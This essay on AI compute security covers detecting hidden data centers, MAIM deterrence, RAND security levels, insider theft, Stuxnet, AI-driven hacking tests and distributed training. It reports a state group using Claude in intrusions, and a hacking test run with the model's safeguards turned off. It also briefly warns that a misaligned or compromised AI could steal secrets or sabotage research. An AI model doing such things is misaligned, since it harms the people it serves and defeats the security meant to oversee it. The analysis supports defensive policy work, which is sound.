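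At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Using a model, it estimated their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow stated in a permit implied almost exactly the same figure. Permits can also indicate a site's peak power demand. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so American owners normally have to declare their number and capacity, and the total capacity is often close to that peak.

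The method is less reliable when analysts misidentify the cooling equipment or can't see it. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside, though Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power.

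In November 2026, Epoch AI applied these methods to Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia. Workers began clearing land there in October 2023, after an official ceremony. A satellite image from June 2025 shows colored smears at the fans on the first building's cooling towers. Satellite cameras can record different colors a moment apart, so the smears mean that the fans were turning, and Epoch AI concluded that the building was operating.

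The other buildings came into use over the next year or so. In March 2026 Epoch AI saw water vapor above the first building but none above a second, which still had a crane over it. By May the second building had moving fans and cars parked outside. A third was operating in August, which brought the campus to its present 170 megawatts. Epoch AI expects one more to open in December 2026, partly because a local government announced a completion filing in September.

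On this evidence, Epoch AI put Horinger's computing capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, or 5.5% on its latest figures for the two sites. Epoch AI could not have produced either number from satellite images alone, and also relied on reports about which chips Huawei uses and what share of the racks it had filled. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2. An analyst who saw only the cooling equipment and assumed American chips would have put Horinger at about 200,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times too high.

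Huawei was not trying to hide Horinger, so the case is better evidence of how much outsiders can learn about an openly built site than of their chances of finding a secret one. As of December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the missing compute is probably in sites that nobody is hiding. Coverage of China is especially thin. When the database had 86 sites, only three were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources.

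### How small a hidden site would have to be

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a data center must be before it looks like any other building. They base their analysis on the power needs of H100 chips, and newer chips would fit more compute into the same space.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building |
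| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

They conclude that outsiders can find most sites above about 10 megawatts if the owners are not hiding them. This threshold is based on a single open-source study by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Recognizing data centers in images is easier than searching a country for them, but intelligence agencies may find smaller sites than public researchers can.

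Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner is actively hiding it, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Colossus 2 is about 15 times the size of that upper end. Inefficient chips would make a site harder to hide because they need more power for the same computing capacity. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing capacity, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 210 megawatts, compared with about 85 megawatts at Colossus 2's ratio.

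The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before a proposed agreement with the US, it could hide 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the US unambiguous evidence of cheating (80% confidence interval, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*). The world now has roughly 42 million H100-equivalents, so China could hide between 42,000 and 590,000 of them. The upper figure is 40% of Colossus 2's compute, and China would probably have to divide it among several sites.

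The estimate assumes that both governments control the supply of new chips and that the US carries out the plan competently. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, explains that the governments would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centers open to each other's auditors. None of these arrangements exists today, so a country could probably hide more. But a government might order sabotage on a strong suspicion, without "unambiguous evidence". The AI Futures Project says its team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains very uncertain.

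When a rival would find a covert site matters as much as whether it would. Horinger's first building took 20 months from land clearing to operation. If a rival had a 10% chance each month of recognizing a site that took as long to build, it would have an 88% chance of doing so before the site opened, compared with only 46% if the monthly chance were 3%.

Even a high chance of detection may not deter a secret project. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites a target of about 90% for detecting significant diversions of nuclear material. If rivals had the same chance of finding a secret AI project, and could always stop one they found, they would still miss one in ten. By the earlier calculation, those odds would not deter a country from a project worth more than ten times its cost.

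### Seeing what happens inside

MAIM also requires rivals to tell a superintelligence project from a harmless one. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can do this reliably and describes four difficulties.

Chips and data centers are a poor measure of progress because better algorithms can make up for less hardware. Arnold gives the example of R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek built for much less than American developers spent on comparable systems. Its release in January 2025 surprised senior US officials, although their agencies had been following Chinese AI for years. Epoch AI's estimates of a site's power are usually within a factor of 1.4, but Aschenbrenner thought secret training methods could be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. A rival that counted every chip correctly could therefore still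 badly misjudge the model's capabilities.

Progress may also be too fast for spies to follow. A government that suspected a breakthrough would have to either attack on the evidence it had or wait for better evidence, perhaps until it was too late. If each side expected the other to attack, both would have a reason to attack first.

Arnold also expects many laboratories to do the work, some of them at several sites, which would strain intelligence agencies' resources. He counts at least a dozen developers of frontier models in the US alone. A centralized project would give a rival fewer organizations to watch, but it might keep its secrets better than a dozen competing companies.

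Finally, Arnold argues that the spying that MAIM requires could cause escalation. A spy who can report a project's progress can probably also steal its methods, and the victim cannot tell which the spy was sent to do. Each side would therefore try to keep the other's spies out and might spread false information to make its own project look less advanced.

These difficulties could lead a government to miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Suppose a rival watches 20 large sites, one of which is building superintelligence, and its analysts correctly classify each site 90% of the time. On average they will flag 0.9 dangerous sites and 1.9 harmless ones, so a flagged site has only about a one-in-three chance of being the dangerous one. Inspections would help, but Arnold objects that MAIM relies partly on AI inspection tools that do not exist yet.

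Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer this in their reply to MAIM's critics, published a month later, arguing that automated research would probably take long enough for spies to notice it. That is reasonable if each side's spies have good access to the other's projects. Arnold agrees with Hendrycks that American labs are easy to spy on, but he thinks Chinese labs are probably much harder to infiltrate, though the models that Chinese companies publish give outsiders some idea of their progress. China might therefore recognize a dangerous American project in time while the US failed to recognize a Chinese one. Hendrycks and Khoja's fallback is to move the red line earlier, but this would help only if the new line were something visible from outside, as MIRI proposes.

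### Nuclear secrets

The Manhattan Project is the usual example of a huge project kept secret. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, with enormous plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, and a bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Most of the workers did not know what they were making. Germany and Japan never discovered how far the project had progressed, and German physicists held in England at first refused to believe that an atomic bomb had been dropped on Hiroshima.

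The Soviet Union, an American ally at the time, knew much more. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that this suggested a secret weapons program. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, later passed details of the bomb to Soviet intelligence. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design.

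The Manhattan Project's secrecy about location is a poor guide to what a government could achieve now, because no country could photograph Tennessee from orbit in 1944. Its secrecy about purpose is still relevant. Residents near Oak Ridge could see that the government was building something very large, but learning its purpose required inside information, which the Soviet Union obtained.

Iran tried to hide two uranium enrichment plants in the satellite era. An Iranian opposition group revealed the one at Natanz in August 2002, while workers were still building its large underground halls. Iran then built a smaller plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. It admitted the plant's existence to international inspectors in September 2009, days before the American, British and French leaders exposed it publicly. American officials said they had been following the site for years. Fordow did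 not begin enriching uranium until more than two years after its exposure, and American bombers attacked it in 2025.

Fordow should have been much easier to hide than a gigawatt data center. It was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, which use a tiny fraction as much electricity and produce little heat. But Iran was already under suspicion after Natanz, so foreign agencies had a strong reason to keep looking. A country that nobody suspected might get further before anyone found its site.

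The historical record also overrepresents failed secrets. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that the public would not know about nuclear work that a state had successfully kept secret. It gives some reasons to think there have been few such cases, including that changes of leadership have led governments to reveal old programs. Nuclear programs are also easy to detect when they test a weapon. The international monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, whereas a developer can test a new AI model without anyone outside the building noticing.

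### The concealer's options

Burial would hide the chips and much of the cooling equipment from satellites. But excavation takes time and leaves tunnel entrances and heaps of rock, and the site must still release its heat. Removing a gigawatt of heat with river water would take about 24 cubic meters of water a second, returned to the river 10°C warmer. Webster speculates in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a large military complex could conceal an AI campus, since outsiders already expect secret construction there. He found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the Beijing site.

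Splitting the project into small sites would make each one harder to recognize. Matching Colossus 2 would take about 148 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each. If each site had a 99% chance of staying hidden, independently of the others, the chance that all of them did would be only 23%. With 15 sites of 100,000 each, a chance of about 95% per site would give a 46% chance that all stayed hidden. The sites would also share builders, suppliers and staff, so one informer might expose many of them. Still, a rival that found a few sites would not have found the whole project. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) reports progress on training one model across distant data centers, which makes splitting a project more useful.

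A government could instead build a large site openly and describe it as an ordinary cloud data center. Another one would attract little attention in many parts of China. Companies have put dozens of data centers, including Huawei's largest, in the southwestern province of Guizhou as part of a government strategy, according to The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026). The disguise would be more convincing if some of the chips served real customers, but this would leave fewer for the project. Customers could also be a security risk. Shah and Feldman (2026) warn that American and Chinese companies already rent space in the same data centers, where a visitor could plant a spying device or tamper with hardware.

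The government might not need to disguise the campus. It could admit that AI models were trained there and keep secret only how capable they were and whether AI systems had taken over the research. This is the easiest form of concealment and probably the hardest for outsiders to defeat, because training a dangerous model can look the same from outside as training a harmless one. But it leaves the campus exposed to missiles, and a rival that cannot tell what is happening inside may assume the worst. The secret would also depend on the loyalty of the people who knew what the chips were doing. The Manhattan Project relied on its scientists in the same way, and two of them, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

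## Whether one project is easier to infiltrate

A centralized project would have one set of buildings, networks and employees to guard, but a spy who got in could reach most of what the country knew about frontier AI.

Whether merging labs helps protect their secrets depends partly on how much those secrets overlap. If five labs each have 50 people who know their lab's most important research ideas, and each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a given year, then each lab has about a 5% chance of a leak. The chance that at least one of the five leaks is 22%. If the labs have discovered much the same things, a rival needs only one leak, so a merged project that told only 50 people would cut the risk from 22% to 5%. If each lab knows different things, one leak gives away about a fifth of the country's secrets. A merged project that shared everything with all 250 people would still have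 a 22% risk, but a single leak could give away all five labs' work.

The leading labs' models have similar abilities, so a thief who wants model weights can choose the lab with the weakest security. A merger would remove that choice, but it might also provoke more serious attacks, as Forethought warned. A scale that RAND published in 2024 helps to show how much that matters.

### Five levels of security

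Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report on how to keep thieves from copying models. Each level describes the attackers that a developer should be able to stop. The report identifies 38 distinct types of attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive coauthored the report.

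| Level | Attackers it should stop | Attacker's budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The same agencies' top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion |

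SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop the same agencies, but SL5 covers their top-priority operations, which may have 100 times the budget of routine ones. A company that is one target among many might face only routine operations, while a national project to achieve AI dominance would clearly be a top priority. If a merger raised security from SL3 to SL4 but also made the project a top priority for China, its defenses would still be one level too low. The merger would do more good if China already gave the separate labs top priority, as Harris and Harris's account of the spying suggests.

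### What the top level would require

In March 2026 an industry task force published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of the requirements for SL5. The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people working for years, with skills well ahead of anything publicly known. The project's network would not connect to outside networks. Inside it, the weights would stay in isolated groups of machines called weight enclaves, which would run only code that staff had tested and approved. Each enclave would occupy a single building, and a physical limit on its connection would restrict how much data could leave.

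The buildings would follow US government standards for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. At least two people with the highest of five clearance levels would have to be in the sensitive areas, and they would escort anyone with a lower clearance. The chips would need new security features, which manufacturers have to design years before production.

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether encryption can protect a long-distance link between sites against a capable state. If it can't, a project in one place would have a clear security advantage over one spread across the country.

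The leading labs do not publish a security level, so accounts of their progress are rough. The speaker in *Security* thought most of them were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Anthropic's policy is compatible with that estimate. Its ASL-3 security standard, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods, but not states that develop new attacks for a particular target. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against those states, especially if AI progress sped up dramatically.

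The gap had not closed by July 2026, when *AI Security Priorities* (2026) called protecting weights against the most capable attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Its draft is mainly for a lab that is close to automating its own research, and OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. A lab could therefore develop automated researchers before it is able to protect their weights.

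Merging the labs wouldn't shorten the wait for Security Level 5 (SL5) much, because new buildings and chips take years no matter who orders them. A government could pay for them sooner, though. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes such a national program, covering hardware, software, staff and facilities, which would give both the government and industry the option of SL5.

### Weights, ideas and sabotage

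To steal weights, a spy needs access to the machines that hold them and a way to remove a very large file unnoticed. The speed limit on an enclave's connection makes the transfer slow. If the weights fill two terabytes and the connection carries one megabit a second, sending the file would take about six months, even if nothing else used the connection. A ten-page description of a new training method would take less than a second at the same speed, so the best protection for ideas is to let fewer people know them.

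Some copying requires no access to the project. In distillation, a rival asks a finished model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The White House has accused China of doing this on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. A national project that kept its best model to itself would avoid the problem, but companies that sell access can only limit it.

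A saboteur only has to change something the developers rely on, not take anything out, and may be able to do so from outside, through a parts supplier or material that ends up in the training data. Thiergart and colleagues therefore propose isolating all outside data until it has passed both automated checks and human review. They also propose different building standards for owners worried about sabotage and stolen ideas as well as stolen weights.

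### Linwei Ding and the public record of theft

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer who joined the company in 2019, shows how much one insider can take. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). A later indictment alleged that he took more than 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. While still at Google, Ding founded a startup in China to train large AI models. Prosecutors said the startup's documents included plans to copy and improve Google's computing platform.

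In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. He found that the trial had produced no evidence that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give it secrets (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The theft convictions stood, and each carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus a day in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding also had to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution.

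Ding's case is good evidence about insiders but weak evidence about Chinese state spying. He took designs for computing infrastructure, not model weights, and did it without the resources of an intelligence agency. Regular vetting might not have caught him. The SL5 draft calls for new checks every 13 to 18 months, depending on the job, and Ding finished his uploads in 12 months. Constant monitoring of what employees copy would have been more likely to catch him.

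Public accounts of state-linked break-ins at AI developers are much vaguer than those of the attempt to trick OpenAI employees. Governments and companies have little reason to publicize a successful intrusion, so no one can infer from the few public reports how often intrusions happen.

### Stuxnet and the limits of covert sabotage

Stuxnet, the best-known case of covert sabotage by computer, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, in Iran, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has formally admitted it. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 installed centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, thought Stuxnet was the likely cause.

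The physical damage lasted only months. Iran had spare centrifuges, and its staff were used to replacing them because the machines were unreliable. Its output of enriched uranium continued to grow in 2010. That June a security company in Belarus discovered the malware, which had spread far beyond Natanz, and researchers around the world began analyzing it. Iran could then clean its systems and look for similar attacks. Obama administration officials estimated that the operation had set Iran back 18 months to two years, according to The New York Times, but skeptics saw little lasting effect.

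Stuxnet worked for as long as it did because the Iranians could mistake the damage for bad luck. A saboteur of an AI project would also have to choose between doing a lot of damage and staying hidden. Making research 5% less productive for two years would delay the project by only 1.2 months, but the developers might never notice. Ruining a three-month training run would cause a longer delay, but they would investigate. Frequent tests and clean copies limit the damage in either case, much as spare centrifuges did at Natanz.

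Merging the labs would make covert sabotage more rewarding, because one operation could slow all of a country's frontier research. It would also make sabotage harder to notice. A company whose models fall behind its competitors' has a reason to look for the cause, but a single national project might have only foreign models to compare itself with. The project could have a second team reproduce important results on separate systems, but that would use up some of the chips and staff that the merger was meant to pool.

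Sabotage can continue to do damage after it is discovered. Once staff find one tampered component, they have to work out what else the saboteur changed. Checking years of code and data could delay the project more than the sabotage itself did, especially if the project is very cautious.

### Foreign staff and the cost of vetting

Many of the best AI researchers in the United States are foreign, and a good number are Chinese, as Hendrycks noted. Most don't want to spy, but a government can threaten relatives who still live under its control. Even so, citizenship is a crude test of loyalty. Among the Soviet spies at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs was a German refugee, but Theodore Hall was born in New York.

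The Trump administration considered barring foreign employees at American labs from accessing frontier models, but industry opposition kept the idea out of an executive order in June 2026, according to Just Security. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent a letter placing controls on certain Anthropic models, which revived fears of a crackdown on foreign researchers. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after two weeks of negotiation.

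A ban could cause some of the leaks it was supposed to prevent. Researchers who lost their jobs would take what they knew with them, and foreign labs would be keen to hire them. Merging the labs would make this worse, because researchers rejected by the merged project would have no other frontier lab in the country to join.

Individual vetting avoids a blanket ban, but it can miss spies and flag honest people. In a project with 2,000 employees, four of them spies, a check that caught 75% of spies and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else would flag three spies and about 100 honest people. Dismissing everyone flagged would still leave one spy. Further investigation could clear many of the honest people, but they couldn't do sensitive work until it was finished.

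Vetting is also harder for private companies. Thiergart and colleagues designed a disclosure form modeled on the government's, with interviews with the employee and their references for the most sensitive jobs, but companies can check the answers only against sources they may lawfully use. The draft suggests that adequate vetting may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or a new law. A presidential memorandum from June 2026 already lists help with vetting among the ways agencies can support willing AI companies.

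Compartments, which limit each employee to the secrets needed for their own work, reduce the damage from whatever vetting misses. But they also keep researchers from hearing about ideas that might help them, and those chance discoveries are a large part of the case for pooling researchers. Approval steps slow research more directly. If an experiment takes two days and approval adds another day, a researcher who runs one experiment at a time completes a third fewer. The SL5 draft tries to limit the delay by letting most experiments run outside the weight enclaves, where the rules are looser.

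### AI as attacker and defender

AI is greatly reducing the human labor needed for the technical part of an intrusion. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, and had succeeded in a few cases. The model did most of the work, and people stepped in mainly for important decisions.

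Tests a year later suggest that newer models can do considerably more. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, reports tests on a simulated company network. The institute hardened the network and did not plant a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, compromised it without human help in all 12 attempts. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The institute had reported the first model to finish a much weaker network only in April, and that model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

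Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several test conditions that made the task easier. The institute turned off the safeguards that normally limit a model's help with hacking. The network was smaller than most corporate networks, and it had automated defenses but no staff to notice an attack and respond. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, but no passwords. However, the institute thinks the models can probably do more than this test measured.

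The safeguards are the least reassuring of these conditions, because a state that stole a model or built an equally good one could run it without them. The absence of defenders in the test matters more. Suppose each attempt on a real project has a 1% chance of success. With nobody watching, an attacker who tried 300 times would have a 95% chance of getting in, and the attempts would cost about $50,000 at the test's median cost. If each failed attempt also had a 5% chance of alerting staff who then shut the attacker out, the chance of getting in would fall to about 17%.

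The test also shows how an insider could become more dangerous. The models started from roughly the position of an attacker with a foothold inside the network. Having no outside connections would make a foothold harder to get, but a spy on the staff or a tampered device might provide one. If AI can then move through the internal systems on its own, software barriers may not contain it, and a project would need physically separate networks for its most important secrets.

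Current models still have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on real software and hardware. The model's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category.

Defenders can use the same abilities. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes AI that hardens systems, spots intrusions and automates the response. A centralized project could test its network with its newest model before any rival had one as good, and fix the weaknesses it found. Separate labs could do this too, but those with weaker models would benefit less unless the leading lab shared its model.

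According to a guest commentary from RUSI, a British defense think tank, if attackers and defenders end up with similar tools, success may depend more on tasks that people still do better, including recruiting insiders. A project could leave foreign agencies fewer people to recruit by replacing many of its researchers with AI systems. But Thiergart and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised AI system could also steal secrets or sabotage research, and their first draft does not yet include defenses designed specifically for that.

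## Whether frontier training can be spread over many sites

A project with many sites gives spies more places to break in, but no single missile can destroy it. Dispersal is fairly easy for work that each site can do alone, but hard for training a frontier model, because all the chips in a run adjust the same model and have to exchange results constantly.

### Why training needs constant communication

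Developers train a model in steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure its errors and calculate a gradient, which gives a small change to each of the model's numbers that should reduce those errors. The chips then apply the changes and start on the next batch.

Training a frontier model is far too much work for one chip, so developers divide it among many. Tensor parallelism splits individual calculations among chips, pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips different layers of the model, and data parallelism gives each group a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch. Tensor parallelism requires chips to exchange data many times within each step, so they need to be close together. NVIDIA therefore favors data and pipeline parallelism between sites.

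Under data parallelism, the sites exchange gradients once per step. Suppose site 1 processes n₁ of the N words in a batch and calculates an average gradient g₁, site 2 processes n₂ words and calculates g₂, and so on. The combined gradient is (n₁g₁ + n₂g₂ + …) / N. Every site applies it to its own copy of the model, which keeps the copies identical. The sites can differ in size, since a smaller one can take a smaller part of the batch.

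No site can start the next training step until the sites have finished exchanging data, so the slowest part of the system limits the speed of the whole run. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros point out in *Multi-Datacenter Training* (2024) that one chip running 10% slow makes the whole run 10% slower. Distance adds further delay. A signal in optical fiber takes about 43 milliseconds to cross the United States and return. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) simulated two linked clusters training models of up to 175 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and found that the best distance between the clusters was 10 to 100 kilometers. One warhead could not hit both clusters at that distance, but they might well depend on the same power grid.

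### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

Much longer distances may be practical if the project builds fast enough links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) describes a hypothetical training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be next to an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and a 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber would connect them. Together the sites would draw 10 gigawatts and hold about 3.7 million chips. In 100 days they would train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

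The design depends on how long each training step lasts. Bigger batches mean fewer exchanges between sites, but above a certain size they hardly improve the gradient. Epoch AI extrapolated from published research and estimated that size at about 1.1 billion tokens. With batches that large, the run would need about 1.8 million steps, with 4.8 seconds for each.

After each step, the sites would pass partial sums of their gradients around the ring in both directions until every site had the total. The fiber adds a delay of about 24 milliseconds. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient comes to about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million billion bits), which a 6-petabit-per-second link can carry in about 190 milliseconds. Each synchronization would therefore take about 220 milliseconds, or less than 5% of the step. Even if the chips did nothing else during every exchange, the run would take at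 most five days longer.

Each link would carry 30 times as much data as MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. Yet the network would cost only about $410 million, because most of the cost of laying fiber comes from digging the trench, and extra strands are cheap. Epoch AI estimated that the data center buildings would cost about $90 billion and the chips $150 billion.

Nobody has built this network, and Epoch AI doubts that these particular power plants could spare so much capacity. Epoch AI designed it to get around electricity shortages, not to survive an attack. Still, the largest of the 23 sites would have only about 8% of the total power, so destroying it would leave about 92% of the chips.

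Spreading a synchronous training run over many sites can make the run more fragile even as it makes the chips safer. Suppose each site is out of action 1% of the time, independently of the others. All 23 would be working at once only 79% of the time, and a run that needed every site would be stopped for the other 21%. A run on a single campus with the same reliability would be stopped only 1% of the time.

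Failures already interrupt training on large clusters, even without an attack. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's experience with a cluster spread over several neighboring buildings. At 100,000 chips, something fails about every 18 minutes. If the whole run has to restart each time, which takes up to 10 minutes, the cluster does useful training only 44% of the time.

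To solve this, Meta divided the cluster into groups of several thousand chips and gave each group its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group stops, and the others continue with slightly smaller batches. This cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised useful time to 80%. The same approach could help a run spread over many sites survive the loss of one, if the remaining sites could regroup quickly.

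### Synchronizing less often

Sites can also use much slower links if they exchange data less often. In *DiLoCo* (short for "distributed low-communication"), Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) proposed that each site train alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges.

All the sites start with the same shared model, θ. Each trains its own copy on its own data for H steps, so that M sites end up with M different versions, θ₁ to θ_M. They then average the changes to get what the researchers call the outer gradient:

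Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] / M

In the simplest version, the new shared model is θ − ηΔ, where η controls the size of the update. If one of the model's numbers starts at 10 and four sites change it to 9, 8, 9 and 10, the average decrease, Δ, is 1. With η set to 1, the new shared value is 9, the average of the four. Douillard and colleagues got better results by adding momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates, so the model changes more when successive updates are in the same direction.

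The sites exchange as much data each time as before, but only once every H steps. If Epoch AI's 23 sites synchronized every 500 steps, they would do so every 40 minutes instead of every 4.8 seconds. Spending two minutes on each exchange would add only 5% to the training time. The links would then need to carry about 10 terabits per second, roughly 600 times less than in the original design, and one of the 120 fiber pairs in each cable would be enough.

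In the main experiment, eight groups of chips trained a model with 150 million parameters and synchronized every 500 steps. The model did slightly better than one trained conventionally with the same compute, with a perplexity of 15.02 against 15.30 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Synchronizing every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. But the largest model tested had 400 million parameters, while Epoch AI's design is for one 180,000 times as large.

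Adding sites may also make training less efficient. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) to estimate that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute. If the penalty kept growing at the same rate, 23 sites would need about 1.8 times as much compute as one, and the 10-gigawatt network would be equivalent to a single 5.4-gigawatt campus. This extrapolation is rough, and newer versions of the method seem to lose less compute.

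### Carrying on when a site drops out

The original DiLoCo still makes every site wait for the slowest one at each exchange. In April 2026 Google DeepMind published a version without this requirement. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) divides the chips into "learners," each with a full copy of the model, and adds a central coordinator that combines their work.

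The coordinator divides the model into 24 fragments and updates one at each step, which keeps the traffic steady. It waits for a minimum number of learners to report, which can be just one, and then allows a short grace period for others to catch up. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text. Then it sends the updated fragment to the learners while they continue training. A learner that has been away for a long time gets a recent copy of the model from another learner and rejoins.

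The team simulated how much of the chips' time would go to useful work if each chip failed about once a year. With 2.4 million chips, one would fail every 13 seconds.

| Number of learners | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| 8 | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 | 99% | 93% | 86% |

The row for one learner is for conventional training by a system that can drop broken chips and continue with the rest. Without that ability, the figure for 2.4 million chips would be 18%. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares 88% for the new method with 27% for conventional training, but the 27% is for a system that can't drop broken chips. The fairer comparison at that scale is with the 58% for a system that can, which still leaves the new method with a large advantage.

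The real training runs used on the order of a thousand chips, far fewer than the simulated clusters, and the researchers removed some chips according to a simulated schedule of failures. A model with 5 billion parameters scored an average of 69.8% on text tests after training with failures typical of 1.2 million chips. A conventionally trained model scored 69.7% under the same conditions. This is good evidence that a small model can train well despite missing learners, but only weak evidence that a model with trillions of parameters could.

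In the most geographically realistic test, eight learners in four regions of the US trained a 12-billion-parameter model over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Douillard reports that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper acknowledges that the comparison is somewhat contrived, because anyone planning a large conventional run would have reserved faster links.

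Two other experiments are relevant to a country that might have to rebuild a project from whatever chips it had left. In one, the system trained a model on two generations of Google chips at once without waiting for the slower ones. In the other, the team doubled the number of learners for part of a run, as if borrowing chips from other work, and finished in 75% of the usual time. Conventional training was no faster with the extra chips because it spent too much time reorganizing and exchanging data. With the new method, a government could respond to an attack by adding chips to a run in progress, including chips that had been serving customers.

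### Random faults and deliberate attacks

The simulated failures hit chips at random, whereas an attacker would choose the parts whose loss would disrupt training most. With 16 equal learners, destroying one would slow training by about 6%, but destroying the coordinator would stop the learners from combining their work.

The coordinator runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips, so a project could keep spares cheaply. Google DeepMind splits it into one part for each learner and assumes that each part keeps working when its learner fails. That assumption is reasonable if a chip breaks, but a missile could destroy both the learner and its part of the coordinator if they were in the same building.

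Losing the coordinator wouldn't destroy the model, since every learner has a copy and the system regularly saves its state. The project could start a new coordinator elsewhere if it had prepared one. A hacker who took control of the coordinator could do more lasting harm, because every learner replaces part of its own model with whatever the coordinator sends. Spreading the learners over many sites wouldn't protect against this. The project would have to work out when the tampering began and go back to a copy saved before then.

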